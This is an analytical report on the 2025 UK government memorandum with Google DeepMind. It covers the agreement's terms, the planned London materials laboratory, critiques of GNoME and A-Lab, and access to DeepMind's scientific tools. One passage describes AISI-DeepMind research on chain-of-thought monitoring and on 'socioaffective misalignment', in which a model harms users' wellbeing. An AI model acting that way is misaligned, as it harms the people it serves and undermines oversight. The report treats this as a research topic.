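# Google DeepMind's 2025 science partnership with the UK government

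## What the two sides agreed in December 2025

On 11 December 2025 the UK government published a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. The memorandum, a signed statement of shared intentions, is voluntary and not legally binding. It lasts three years and covers AI in public services, scientific research and security. At the same time, DeepMind announced that it would open an automated laboratory for materials research in the UK in 2026. In such a laboratory, robots do much of the work of making and measuring samples, under human supervision.

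DeepMind started in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there, though Google has owned it since 2014 (Kahn, 2025, *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*). DeepMind works on Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, and on specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry for research and technology policy, signed for the government. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models and researches their risks for the government, also matters to the security part of the agreement.

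The memorandum's joint aims are to deliver the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy and the state, and to prepare the country for "transformative AI". In the accompanying government press release, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spoke of lower energy bills and more efficient public services. DeepMind also wants partnerships with other governments, and Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government* that they hoped to "offer a blueprint for other countries".

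### The three parts of the memorandum

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is under a thousand words long and contains no targets or timetable, so its verbs are the best guide to how far each side committed itself.

The commitments are weakest on public services. DeepMind "may offer" engineering expertise to government departments and to the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a government team that builds AI tools for the public sector. DeepMind and Google Cloud, Google's cloud computing business, "will explore" a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments. DeepMind "will seek to develop" a version of Gemini that follows the national curriculum for England and meets the government's expectations for safety in education. None of this wording requires the companies to deliver a product or service. DeepMind makes one firmer commitment, that it "will also support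 research" into AI in education and its effect on teaching and learning, but without specifying a sum, partner or date.

The memorandum's firmest promise is on science. British researchers "will receive priority access" to DeepMind's latest scientific tools, including AI co-scientist (for research hypotheses), AlphaEvolve (algorithms), AlphaGenome (DNA) and WeatherNext (weather forecasts). However, the memorandum does not define "priority" or specify whom British scientists would come ahead of, how many of them would benefit, or what they would pay. On laboratories, the two sides "will work together to support the launch of automated R&D and lab facilities" and will address the practical obstacles to setting them up. DeepMind "will continue to collaborate" with the government and scientists to decide which fields most need "AI-ready datasets", meaning data in a form that AI systems can use.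 The memorandum gives one example, fusion energy.

Almost every verb in the security part is "will", but most of the commitments are to activities with no definite end. DeepMind "will deepen its work" with AISI by exchanging more technical information about the most advanced models, including signs that AI progress is accelerating, economic effects and new security risks. It "will also collaborate" with the government on national cyber defence, but only "to explore" the use of AI there. The most concrete item is "priority technical access" for AISI to DeepMind's frontier (most capable) models. AISI was already testing those models under a voluntary arrangement, and it is hard to tell from the wording how much the memorandum adds.

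### The general terms

The memorandum takes effect on the date of the last signature and lasts 36 months. The published version has no signing date, but the government announced the signing on 11 December 2025, so the memorandum should end around December 2028.

DSIT calls the agreement "voluntary, not legally binding", and it does not affect any binding contracts that the two sides already have or may later make. It creates no financial commitments or obligation to pursue any particular commercial agreement. Taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" DeepMind or its affiliates in any current or future competitive process. DSIT intends any future procurement to comply fully with the law, and neither side intends to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest in later procurements. Data protection law, including the UK GDPR, applies to any data they share,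 and they must have an appropriate data-sharing agreement before processing personal data between them.

The company's contracting party is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, which the memorandum refers to as "Google DeepMind". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, signed for it. Liz Kendall, then secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, signed for DSIT "on behalf of the Crown". The press release accurately describes Google DeepMind as "British-founded", but the government's agreement is with its American parent.

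The memorandum has no clause on progress reports, disputes or withdrawal. Neither side has to publish an account of what it has done, and neither could sue the other over a broken promise. Such memoranda are not unusual for the UK. Narayan (2026), in the written parliamentary answer *Government Departments*, listed OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA among the other companies with which the government had signed AI-related memoranda.

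### Where the publicity went further than the text

The pledge to open a specific laboratory appears only in the publicity. Hassabis and colleagues wrote that DeepMind would establish its first automated laboratory in the UK in 2026, for materials science. According to the press release, it would open "next year" and focus particularly on superconductors, materials that carry electricity with no resistance. The memorandum's sentence about supporting "facilities" does not specify an owner, site, subject or year. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords, later described the laboratory as an independent DeepMind initiative, announced "alongside" the memorandum and fully funded by the company (Lloyd 2025, in *Google*). If DeepMind opened the laboratory late, or never opened it, the company would break a public promise but would not breach any term of the memorandum.

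Successive accounts of the deal described the plans for fusion more ambitiously. In the memorandum, fusion is an example of a field that might need better datasets. In the press release, under the heading of clean energy, DeepMind "will work with the government and UK scientific community" on AI-enabled fusion research. Kahn then reported in *Fortune* that the company was "pledging to accelerate breakthroughs" in clean energy, including fusion.

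On scientific tools, the memorandum goes further than the press release, promising access to DeepMind's "latest" models and tools rather than "existing" ones. That could matter over three years, since DeepMind will presumably release new systems in that time. Only the press release says that DSIT and DeepMind "will now work together to determine priority access", which means that on the day of the announcement they had not yet settled what the main scientific benefit consisted of.

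The memorandum is voluntary, is not binding and includes no financial commitments, according to the notes to editors at the foot of the government's announcement. The announcement opens by promising "public services fit for the modern age and a more secure country". It lists the items on fusion, schools and Gemini for Government among the things the partnership "could also lead to".

Much of the confusion was about the laboratory's funding, for which DeepMind gave no figure in either announcement. eWeek's *Google DeepMind and UK Team Up for £5B AI Deal* (2025) described the laboratory as having £5 billion in backing. That sum is an earlier Google commitment to AI infrastructure and research in the UK, made before President Trump's state visit in September 2025. The press release mentions it as background on Google's previous support for British technology, which may explain the error.

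Two other large sums in the press release also come from outside the partnership. The £137 million is the government's own budget for its AI for Science Strategy, which the partnership is meant to "strengthen". A week after the signing, Kendall (2025) wrote to a House of Commons committee that this money would give UK researchers tools and infrastructure to speed up work on new drugs and treatments. She did not mention the memorandum. The other sum, more than £24.25 billion, is private investment in UK technology that the government said the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal had helped to secure in November 2025 alone. The two countries had agreed that deal, which covers cooperation in science and technology, during the state visit. In the memorandum, DeepMind commits to "supporting the goals and implementation" of the deal but takes on no separate task under it.

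### Schools and planning offices

DeepMind supported the public-service plans with figures from trials that were already under way or complete. The best known comes from a pilot in Northern Ireland, where Hassabis and colleagues reported that Gemini had saved teachers "an average of 10 hours per week" on administration and lesson planning. A photo caption in the same post gives the figure as "up to 10 hours". Both can be true only if every teacher saved exactly ten hours. The post does not state how many teachers took part or how the time was measured, so the figure is best read as the company's description of a promising pilot. It also does not show whether pupils learned more.

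DeepMind cited a better kind of evidence on learning itself, a randomised controlled trial by the education company Eedi. Students who had short AI tutoring sessions under teachers' supervision were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve new problems on later topics than students who worked with human tutors alone. Hassabis and colleagues called the trial exploratory. The supervised tutoring it tested is also quite different from the product in the memorandum, a version of Gemini adapted to the English curriculum. The blog post is even more cautious about that product than the memorandum: DeepMind was "exploring how to tailor" the model.

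The planning example concerns Extract, a tool that uses Gemini to turn old planning documents into digital data for local councils. Converting a document took up to two hours by the existing method, and Hassabis and colleagues wrote that Extract "will" do it in 40 seconds. This was a forecast, because i.AI was still trialling the tool, but Kahn reported it as something the tool already does. The comparison uses the longest time for the old method and a single figure for the new one, and it leaves out error rates and the time a planner would spend checking the output. Digitising a document is also only one step in a planning decision, so even if the forecast holds, the time saving on the whole decision could be much smaller. The trial began before the memorandum, so its success would not be a result of the memorandum.

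### The research agreement with the AI Security Institute

On 11 December, AISI and DeepMind announced a second memorandum, on research. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) presented it as a step beyond testing DeepMind's most capable models, which AISI had done since it began in November 2023. The two would now also study basic questions of safety together. They are to share access to DeepMind's proprietary models, data and ideas, publish joint reports and hold technical discussions.

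Isaac and Larter set out three areas of research. The first is monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering. Researchers hope to catch unsafe intentions there before the model acts on them, and staff of both organisations had already worked on a paper about the method with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The second is what DeepMind calls socioaffective misalignment, in which a model follows its instructions correctly but still behaves in ways that harm the user's wellbeing. The third is AI's effect on the economy. Researchers will simulate real-world tasks in different settings, and experts will score and validate them. The team will then sort the tasks by features such as complexity and how representative they are, to help predict long-term effects on the labour market.

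AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only two "initial" areas, chain-of-thought monitoring and the economic work, and leaves out social and emotional effects. This may only mean that work on the third area was to start later, since Kahn attributed all three areas to the government as well as to DeepMind.

AISI tests DeepMind's models for danger, and the joint research programme now also makes DeepMind its research partner. Kahn asked William Isaac, a principal scientist at DeepMind, whether the institute could stay objective. Isaac did not answer directly. He said that the research agreement set up "a separate kind of relationship" from the other dealings between the two, that it covered future questions rather than present models, and that the results would be public. He added that no money changes hands and that each side contributes staff and resources. These are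 reasonable safeguards against a financial conflict, but they do less to prevent a subtler one, because an institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access to models and data could lose that access by giving a harsh verdict.

### After DSIT

On 25 February, nearly eleven weeks after the announcement, the government said in another written answer, *DeepMind* (Lloyd, 2026), that implementation had begun but was "still in its early phases for many commitments", including the datasets.

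Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *British new PM Burnham forms new cabinet* (2026). That day he also abolished DSIT, the three-year-old department that had signed the memorandum. Most of its work went to an enlarged business ministry under Jonathan Reynolds, according to Jones (2026), in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*. Kendall and the science minister, Patrick Vallance, both left the government, as Times Higher Education reported in *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*.

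The Cabinet Office's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), assigns functions to departments but does not mention the memorandum. The subjects the memorandum covers are now split between three departments. Science is with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), AI strategy and AISI are with the Cabinet Office, and part of the digital work went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Ball (2026) reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that i.AI would also go to DCMS, and Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that cyber security was on DCMS's list.

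| Subject in the memorandum | Department since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI adoption in the public sector | Cabinet Office |
| Engineering help for i.AI | DCMS, according to Ball |
| Priority access, laboratories and scientific datasets | DBIST, which holds the science brief |
| Access and research with AISI | Cabinet Office |
| National cyber resilience | DCMS, according to Koopman |

In a September letter reported by Koopman, ministers admitted that a "small number of policy areas" still had no department. Kendall signed the memorandum on behalf of the Crown, so it need not end with her department, but no minister has publicly taken it over by name. The most likely candidate is Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who answered questions about such memoranda at DSIT and whose post now spans the Cabinet Office and DBIST. The science commitments would also concern Chris McDonald, who signed a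 letter to Parliament in September as DBIST's minister for science, innovation and investment (McDonald, 2026).

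## The automated materials laboratory: the plan, the case for it and the doubts

In DeepMind's December 2025 announcement, Hassabis and colleagues wrote that the company would build the laboratory "from the ground up" around Gemini, with robots making and measuring "hundreds of materials per day" and a multidisciplinary team overseeing the research. They expected this to shorten the search for useful new materials considerably. Besides superconductors, they hoped for better batteries, solar cells and computer chips.

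### The case for the laboratory

Software can now propose millions of new crystals, but someone still has to make each one and check the result. Khan (2026), in *How AI and Automation Are Changing Materials Discovery*, concluded that plausible compounds are now easy to propose but not to make. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in inorganic chemistry, puts the number of predicted stable structures in the millions and the number that chemists had made at "several hundred". Supporters of the laboratory expect robots directed by Gemini to close that gap by making and checking candidates much faster than people can.

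Artem Mishchenko, the specialist in two-dimensional materials who leads the laboratory's creation, made a second argument in the abstract of a September 2026 talk for the University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium. He said that most AI models for materials learn from computed data, which often differ from experimental results, and that better models would need measured data, including the "negative results" that researchers tend to overlook. This may be the stronger argument, because a laboratory that recorded every failure would produce valuable data even if it never found a superconductor.

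Pushmeet Kohli, who co-wrote DeepMind's announcement, makes the broadest claim. His *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) describes AI as the newest instrument of science and says it is already producing breakthroughs in fields including materials science. Outside the company, the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Robot Lab*, called the plan "a very big deal" and compared it to the way AlphaGo, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned Go. The comparison is flawed because a Go program can play millions of practice games with a clear winner each time, while a single experiment in a materials laboratory can take hours and its result may be ambiguous.

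### Why superconductors, and why they are hard to find

All known practical superconductors need cooling or high pressure, which makes them expensive to use. Hassabis and colleagues wrote that a superconductor that worked at ambient temperature and pressure could allow cheap medical imaging and cut losses in electricity grids. According to Electronic Specifier's *Google DeepMind to open Gemini-integrated research lab in UK*, the announcement also listed new transport technologies and faster progress to net zero as possible benefits.

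A model can estimate whether a crystal will be stable, but most stable crystals are not useful superconductors, and physicists have no reliable way to calculate for every kind of material whether it will superconduct and at what temperature. The search is also very large, as Gregoire, Zhou and Haber estimate in *Combinatorial materials synthesis* that at least billions of synthesis recipes could lead to materials with unique properties. They give one reason for optimism about superconductors. Most technologies depend on how several materials behave together in a device, but room-temperature superconductivity is a property of a single material, so a laboratory can look for it one sample at a time.

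### The closed loop

DeepMind's job advertisements call the facility the Materials Discovery Laboratory and contain more technical detail than the announcement. They describe a closed loop, in which software picks an experiment, machines run it, and the result guides the next choice. In outline, the steps are:

1. **Predict.** AI models propose compounds that nobody has made and estimate their properties.
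2. **Choose.** Software and researchers select the candidates to try, along with the ingredients, temperatures and times.
3. **Synthesise.** Machines make the samples. One method is to mix powders and heat them in a furnace. Another is to deposit a thin film on a wafer in a vacuum chamber, varying the mixture of elements from place to place. Google DeepMind's *Materials Laboratory Scientist, Thin Films, DeepMind* mentions screening "thousands of compositions on a single wafer".
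4. **Characterise.** X-ray diffraction reveals how the atoms are arranged, and electron microscopes show the sample's surface and composition. Neither shows that a sample superconducts, so the laboratory also needs electrical and magnetic measurements.
5. **Update.** The results go back to the models, which use them to make the next predictions.

Google DeepMind's *Senior Laboratory Automation Engineer* advertises a job connecting these steps. The engineer would write the software that links furnaces, diffractometers and robots to the "central AI models", and would set up sensors to record every experiment in full. People would still do much of the work. Google DeepMind's *Laboratory Manager, Material Discovery* lists duties such as maintaining the furnaces and vacuum systems, keeping supplies stocked and complying with COSHH, the British rules on hazardous substances.

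### Who is building it, and whether it has opened

Lloyd told the House of Lords on 29 December 2025 that the government neither funds the laboratory nor helps run it. A further question in January was about safety, transparency and accountability under the partnership, with the laboratory as one of two specific concerns. Lloyd's answer of 2 February, on Parallel Parliament as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described AISI's work with DeepMind but gave no new information about the laboratory.

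Google DeepMind was planning the laboratory before the agreement. Its job advertisement, *Materials Laboratory Scientist*, sought someone to design, equip and run a new laboratory in London in "a founding role". The deadline was "Tuesday 22nd July". That date fell on a Tuesday in 2025, more than four months before the government published the memorandum. Mishchenko has led the laboratory's creation since November 2025, according to *Prof. Artem Mischenko*, his profile at the University of Manchester, where he is an honorary professor.

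DeepMind therefore did not get the idea of a laboratory, or of putting it in London, from the agreement. Talks with the government could have begun before July 2025, and official support may have affected the laboratory's size or the timing of the announcement. But there is no public evidence that DeepMind would have built it elsewhere, or not built it, without the agreement.

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the laboratory's opening or its address. The most recent mention is in the biography for Mishchenko's talk on 24 September, which states that he "leads the creation" of the laboratory. Biographies can be out of date, but DeepMind would have good reason to publicise an opening, so the laboratory has probably not opened. The company promised it for 2026 and has less than a month left to meet that date.

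### GNoME: millions of predictions

DeepMind's best-known work on materials is GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), which Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) presented in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. Their software generated more than a billion candidate structures by modifying known crystals, and a neural network estimated the energy of each. The researchers recalculated the energies of the promising ones with density functional theory, a standard approximation from quantum mechanics, and retrained the network on the results. Over six rounds, the share of the network's picks that passed this calculation rose from under 6% to over 80%. This was also a closed loop, but it used calculations instead of experiments.

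A compound counted as stable if no combination of other known compounds with the same overall composition had lower energy. About 2.2 million structures were stable when compared with previously known compounds, and 381,000 of them remained stable when also compared with each other. Other scientists had independently made 736 of these, which is good evidence that the method can find crystals that exist. But 736 is only about 0.2% of the total, and chemists do not choose what to make at random, so the matches are a poor guide to the other 99.8%.

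Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, welcomed the approach but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Their main objection was that GNoME doesn't account for disorder. In real crystals, similar elements usually spread at random over the same positions. GNoME's calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero and give each element its own position, so a familiar mixture can look like a new compound. One GNoME entry puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, although the two are almost the same size and carry the same charge. If they mix, as the critics expect, the supposedly new crystal has the same structure as a known lanthanum compound.

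The two chemists picked ten entries at random from the database of 384,870 and found a known counterpart for the structure of every one. The sample is so small that this result would not be surprising even if only about three-quarters of all entries had known counterparts. Their check of the whole database is more convincing. Its four most common types of crystal symmetry, which cover about 34% of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry, whereas only one of the 24 most common types among known crystals lacks one. One would expect this pattern if the software were predicting ordered structures for materials that are disordered in nature. The chemists also counted 41,667 entries, about 11%, that contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium and are therefore unlikely to be of much practical use.

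Merchant and colleagues had already acknowledged that later discoveries could displace some of their compounds. They had also rechecked part of the list with a more accurate calculation, and 84% of the two- and three-element compounds still came out as stable. This supports the calculated energies but does not answer the objection about disorder.

### A-Lab: what the robots made

A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is the closest published precedent for DeepMind's plan. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), co-written by two of GNoME's researchers, describes the lab's attempts to make 57 target compounds, by the corrected count. The team used DeepMind's data to help choose them. Models trained on published recipes proposed up to five recipes for each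 target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction, and other models identified what the sample contained. If the target made up half the sample or less, the software tried a different recipe.

In 17 days the laboratory tested 353 recipes and made 36 of the 57 targets, or 63%. Thirty of these came from recipes based on the literature, so the feedback loop accounted for only six. But in one case, where the early recipes produced intermediate compounds that had little tendency to turn into the target, the software found a route through a different intermediate and raised the yield by about 70%.

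These figures are less impressive than the original ones. The paper's original title included the words "novel materials", according to the University of Minnesota's *Collaborative breakthrough AI research involving Assistant Professor Chris Bartel published in Nature*. The paper first reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets, a result that *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* repeats.

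In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined 43 reported products, including partial successes, and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds were probably known compounds with disordered atoms. They also concluded that software could not yet reliably interpret X-ray patterns of powders. A later paper, *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, used a computer search to find close geometric matches for all 43 in the main database of known inorganic crystals, although a close match can be a different compound with different elements.

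The A-Lab team replied in January 2026 with a correction (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). They explained that they had meant the materials were new to their software, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-examined the other 40 successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found the evidence for four inconclusive.

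The critics were largely right about novelty. The team has a better case that its robots made most of their targets, but that depends partly on the definition of success. In the corrected paper, a partially disordered version of a target counts as a success, but Leeman and colleagues would often regard that version as a compound chemists already knew. The critics' standard is the one that matters for DeepMind's laboratory, because its purpose is to find new materials.

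### What "hundreds of materials per day" would mean

A-Lab averaged about 21 recipes and about two successful targets a day. Making hundreds of materials a day would be a big advance if DeepMind meant separate compounds, each made in bulk and properly identified. That number would be much easier to reach if every spot on a wafer counted as a material. DeepMind has not published a definition, though its social media post, which ForkLog quoted, used the more cautious phrase "new candidate materials".

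| Laboratory | Samples a day | What one sample is |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, 2023 | About 21 | A powder made from one recipe |
| University of Liverpool's mobile robot, according to Khan | 86 | One experiment on a photocatalyst mixture |
| Inkjet printing, according to Gregoire and colleagues | About 400,000 | A one-millimetre square of thin film |
| DeepMind's plan | "Hundreds" | Not defined |

The printing method is by far the fastest, but it is best suited to metal oxides, and Gregoire and colleagues rated its quality control as poor. They also warned that a laboratory making between ten and 10,000 materials a day would need years or decades to cover a meaningful share of the possible materials. At 300 a day, DeepMind would need about nine years to try a million recipes, and about 9,000 years to try a billion. The plan therefore depends on AI choosing the recipes well.

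Measurement errors are a further problem. If one candidate in 10,000 were a real find, and the laboratory's tests always recognised it but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, then testing 10,000 candidates would produce one real find and about 100 false alarms. At 300 candidates a day, that is about one discovery a month and three false alarms a day. Doubling the speed would double both and leave the ratio unchanged. Better predictions would help far more. If one candidate in 100 were real, there would be only about one false alarm for each find. A second test with the same error rate would also help far more than speed, provided that it did not repeat the first test's mistakes, for example by misreading disorder in the same way.

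### Automated laboratories in 2025 and 2026

A-Lab now runs experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026). But when a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the robots cannot always recover, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely.

Other laboratories have had similar trouble connecting the stages. *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (Attwood, 2026) describes a University of Nottingham project in which AI chose the compositions of candidate materials for heat-resistant coatings and robots prepared them. The team's professor of coatings said that a key challenge was getting robots to work reliably across the stages, especially when they combined liquids with high-temperature furnaces. In tests of AutoLabs, which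 turns ordinary language into instructions for laboratory robots, the physical robot fully carried out two of five experiments, according to R&D World. The German system MINERVA did better on a well-defined job, automatically making, purifying and measuring seven materials from five classes (Zaki, Prinz and Ruehle, 2025, *A Self-Driving Lab for Nano- and Advanced Materials Synthesis*).

In a November seminar, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt (2025) argued that prediction tools still often mistake known disordered materials for new ordered ones. His example was a compound predicted by MatterGen, Microsoft's system for designing materials. When researchers made the compound, it was disordered.

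DeepMind's recent results are more encouraging. The company and the chemistry firm Molecule.one said they had invented and confirmed a chemical process "near-autonomously" in 31 days (chemeurope.com, *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*). That work involved drug-like molecules, and the solids DeepMind wants to make in London pose different problems. A more relevant advance came in August 2026, when DeepMind extended its AI co-scientist from suggesting hypotheses to planning experiments and controlling laboratory equipment. Le Fil IA's *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* (2026) reported that the company had tested the system in three fields, including the synthesis of new materials, and had confirmed the results by experiment. DeepMind therefore has software for much of the closed loop, but there is no public sign that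 the London laboratory is using it.

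## Priority access to DeepMind's scientific tools

Hassabis and colleagues argued for the partnership by comparing DeepMind's scientific AI to the microscope and the telescope, which help researchers in many fields tackle harder problems. The UK government's press release also likened the tools to an "AI microscope". On this view, British scientists who use the tools early should make discoveries sooner and gain skills that their rivals lack. The telescope is the better comparison for priority access, because time on a large telescope is scarce and observatories have rules for sharing it. Priority is valuable only if a tool is similarly scarce, and during 2026 Google made all four of the tools in the memorandum much easier to get.

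### What the four tools do

**AI co-scientist** takes a research goal written in ordinary language and returns ranked hypotheses with a research proposal. It consists of several "agents", each a Gemini model with its own job. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), one agent proposes hypotheses based on the literature, and another groups similar ones to keep the search broad. A "virtual peer reviewer" criticises the hypotheses. A ranking agent then runs a tournament of simulated debates between pairs of hypotheses, and other agents combine and refine the winners.

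In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested Co-Scientist on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They asked it which existing drugs might also work against the disease. Cancer specialists chose five of its 30 top suggestions, and three of the five worked against leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Specialists picked three, and one, KIRA6, also worked against the cells.

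KIRA6 halved the viability of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, against 180 for the non-leukaemic control cells. That 18-fold gap is promising, because a doctor would want a dose that kills the cancer and spares other cells. But the figures for the other three types of leukaemia cell were 144, 870 and 1,750, so two of the four types were less sensitive than the control cells. The experiment also had no comparison group of drugs that specialists had chosen without the AI, so it is hard to tell how much the AI added to their judgement.

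In a separate test, biomedical experts ranked four AI systems' answers to 11 research problems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 every system would average if the experts had no preference. Those results predate the August 2026 upgrade for planning experiments and running equipment, which also let the system write scientific papers, according to Le Fil IA.

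**AlphaEvolve** improves computer programs. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) explains that the user supplies a working program and an automatic test that scores it. Gemini writes modified versions, the test scores each one, and AlphaEvolve keeps the best and varies them again. The test runs on the user's own computers (InfoQ, 2026), which should help researchers with confidential data. However, the search improves only what the test measures, so a careless test can lead to a program that scores well but is useless.

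A laboratory at Old Dominion University, in the United States, used AlphaEvolve to search for programs that model how death rates change with age. According to the laboratory's account, quoted in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), in about 500 evaluations AlphaEvolve arrived at a formula that researchers had published in the 1990s and raised another model's composite score by 19%. The laboratory said AlphaEvolve had "no prior knowledge of that literature", which is doubtful because Gemini's training data probably included it. A result from PacBio, which makes DNA sequencing machines, has clearer practical value. AlphaEvolve improved the software that corrects the machines' errors, and mistakes in detecting genetic variants fell by 30%.

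**AlphaGenome** predicts what changes in DNA do. The press release wrongly described it as "using AI to sequence strands of DNA", and ITPro's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to boost AI research* repeated the error. Laboratory machines do the sequencing, which means reading the order of the letters in a DNA sample. According to Scientific American, AlphaGenome starts from a known sequence of up to a million letters and predicts thousands of molecular properties related to gene activity. Researchers can change one letter, run the model again and compare the two predictions. Scientific American also reported that DeepMind trained the model only on human and mouse DNA, and that it can miss real effects.

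Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter applied AlphaGenome's predictions to the genomes of more than 54,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. He found 22% more genetic associations in DNA that does not code for proteins, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026). DeepMind announced a successor, AlphaGenome 2, in November 2026 (Dotson, *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*, 2026).

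**WeatherNext** uses current conditions around the world to produce many possible forecasts for up to 15 days ahead. In DeepMind's tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its cyclone model's three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which lists the UK Met Office among the collaborators. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) describes the September upgrade, which uses live satellite data, makes a new forecast every hour and maps temperature on a 5-kilometre grid, compared with 25 kilometres in the previous version.

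### What "priority" adds

| Tool | Access in December 2025 | Access in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI co-scientist | Test partners and selected organisations | Individual researchers can register with Google Labs, which has been opening access gradually |
| AlphaEvolve | Private preview, by application to Google Cloud | Any Google Cloud customer |
| AlphaGenome | Free online interface for non-commercial research | Free model for academic use, plus a free website of predictions |
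| WeatherNext | Google's forecasts, without the model's code | Free code and weights for WeatherNext 2; WeatherNext 3 forecast data through Google Cloud |

Priority access would have helped British scientists least with AlphaGenome. More than 3,000 scientists were already using it when DeepMind released it openly on 28 January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Even if British scientists had received access on the day the partnership was announced, their head start on the open release would have lasted only seven weeks. The head start could have lasted about five months for AI co-scientist, seven for AlphaEvolve and eight for WeatherNext 2's code.

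Some British researchers also had early access before the memorandum. Gottweis and colleagues described how scientists at Imperial College London asked co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic resistance genes, spread between bacterial species. Its top hypothesis, produced within two days, matched the team's unpublished finding. The result is impressive, but the scientists already knew the answer, so they knew which question was worth asking. Kohli and Matias also mention a multi-year collaboration with the Crick Institute in London in *Gemini for Science*. Such work should not count as a benefit of priority access unless the agreement expanded it.

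Even for tools that anyone can now use, priority could mean earlier access to new versions, more computing time or help from DeepMind's engineers. Google's 2026 launches gave British scientists no visible advantage of this kind. Neither of the two May announcements about co-scientist mentions priority for the UK, and Google offered WeatherNext 3's forecast data to researchers and businesses worldwide at the same time. British scientists may still have had private arrangements.

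The December 2025 documents left most of the terms of access unsettled. DSIT's memorandum offers the "UK's scientific research community" access, but it is unclear whether that includes scientists at private companies. The documents do not specify how DeepMind would choose between applicants or how much each could use the tools. They also leave open who would own an invention that began as a co-scientist hypothesis, which could matter a great deal if it led to a profitable drug. The cost of access is also unsettled, which matters most for AlphaEvolve because Google sells it through its cloud business.

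### What American and European researchers were offered

In the same month as the UK agreement, DeepMind offered scientists at all 17 of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories "accelerated access" to the same four tools. Kohli and Lue wrote in *Google DeepMind Supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis* that the laboratories could use co-scientist immediately and would get the other three in early 2026. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has since run AlphaEvolve with its Frontier supercomputer to test ways of speeding up scientific code.

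In July 2026 Google added $40 million in AI usage and cloud credits for researchers in the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme for AI in science. *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery* (Kohli and Narain, 2026) also promised tens of thousands of laboratory staff a year of Gemini for Government.

In October 2026 DeepMind and Google Cloud made a smaller offer to Europe, promising up to 200 researchers direct access to their scientific tools and $3 million in computing credits, according to Reuters' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud to allow European researchers access to frontier models* (2026). That comes to $15,000 each if all 200 places are filled. The European Commission will choose the researchers from the beneficiaries of RAISE, its programme for AI in science, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Google diz que liberará a grupo de pesquisadores o acesso a modelos* (2026).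 The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reports that companies making pledges under RAISE also face an annual review, and that progress will be presented at future summits.

The UK announced its arrangement first, but in much less detail. DeepMind has also promised American government scientists early access to the same tools, so British scientists probably can't have much priority. The two promises are compatible if "priority" means access before the general public, but the UK would then share that priority with a much larger research system with a published budget.

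### The AlphaFold comparison

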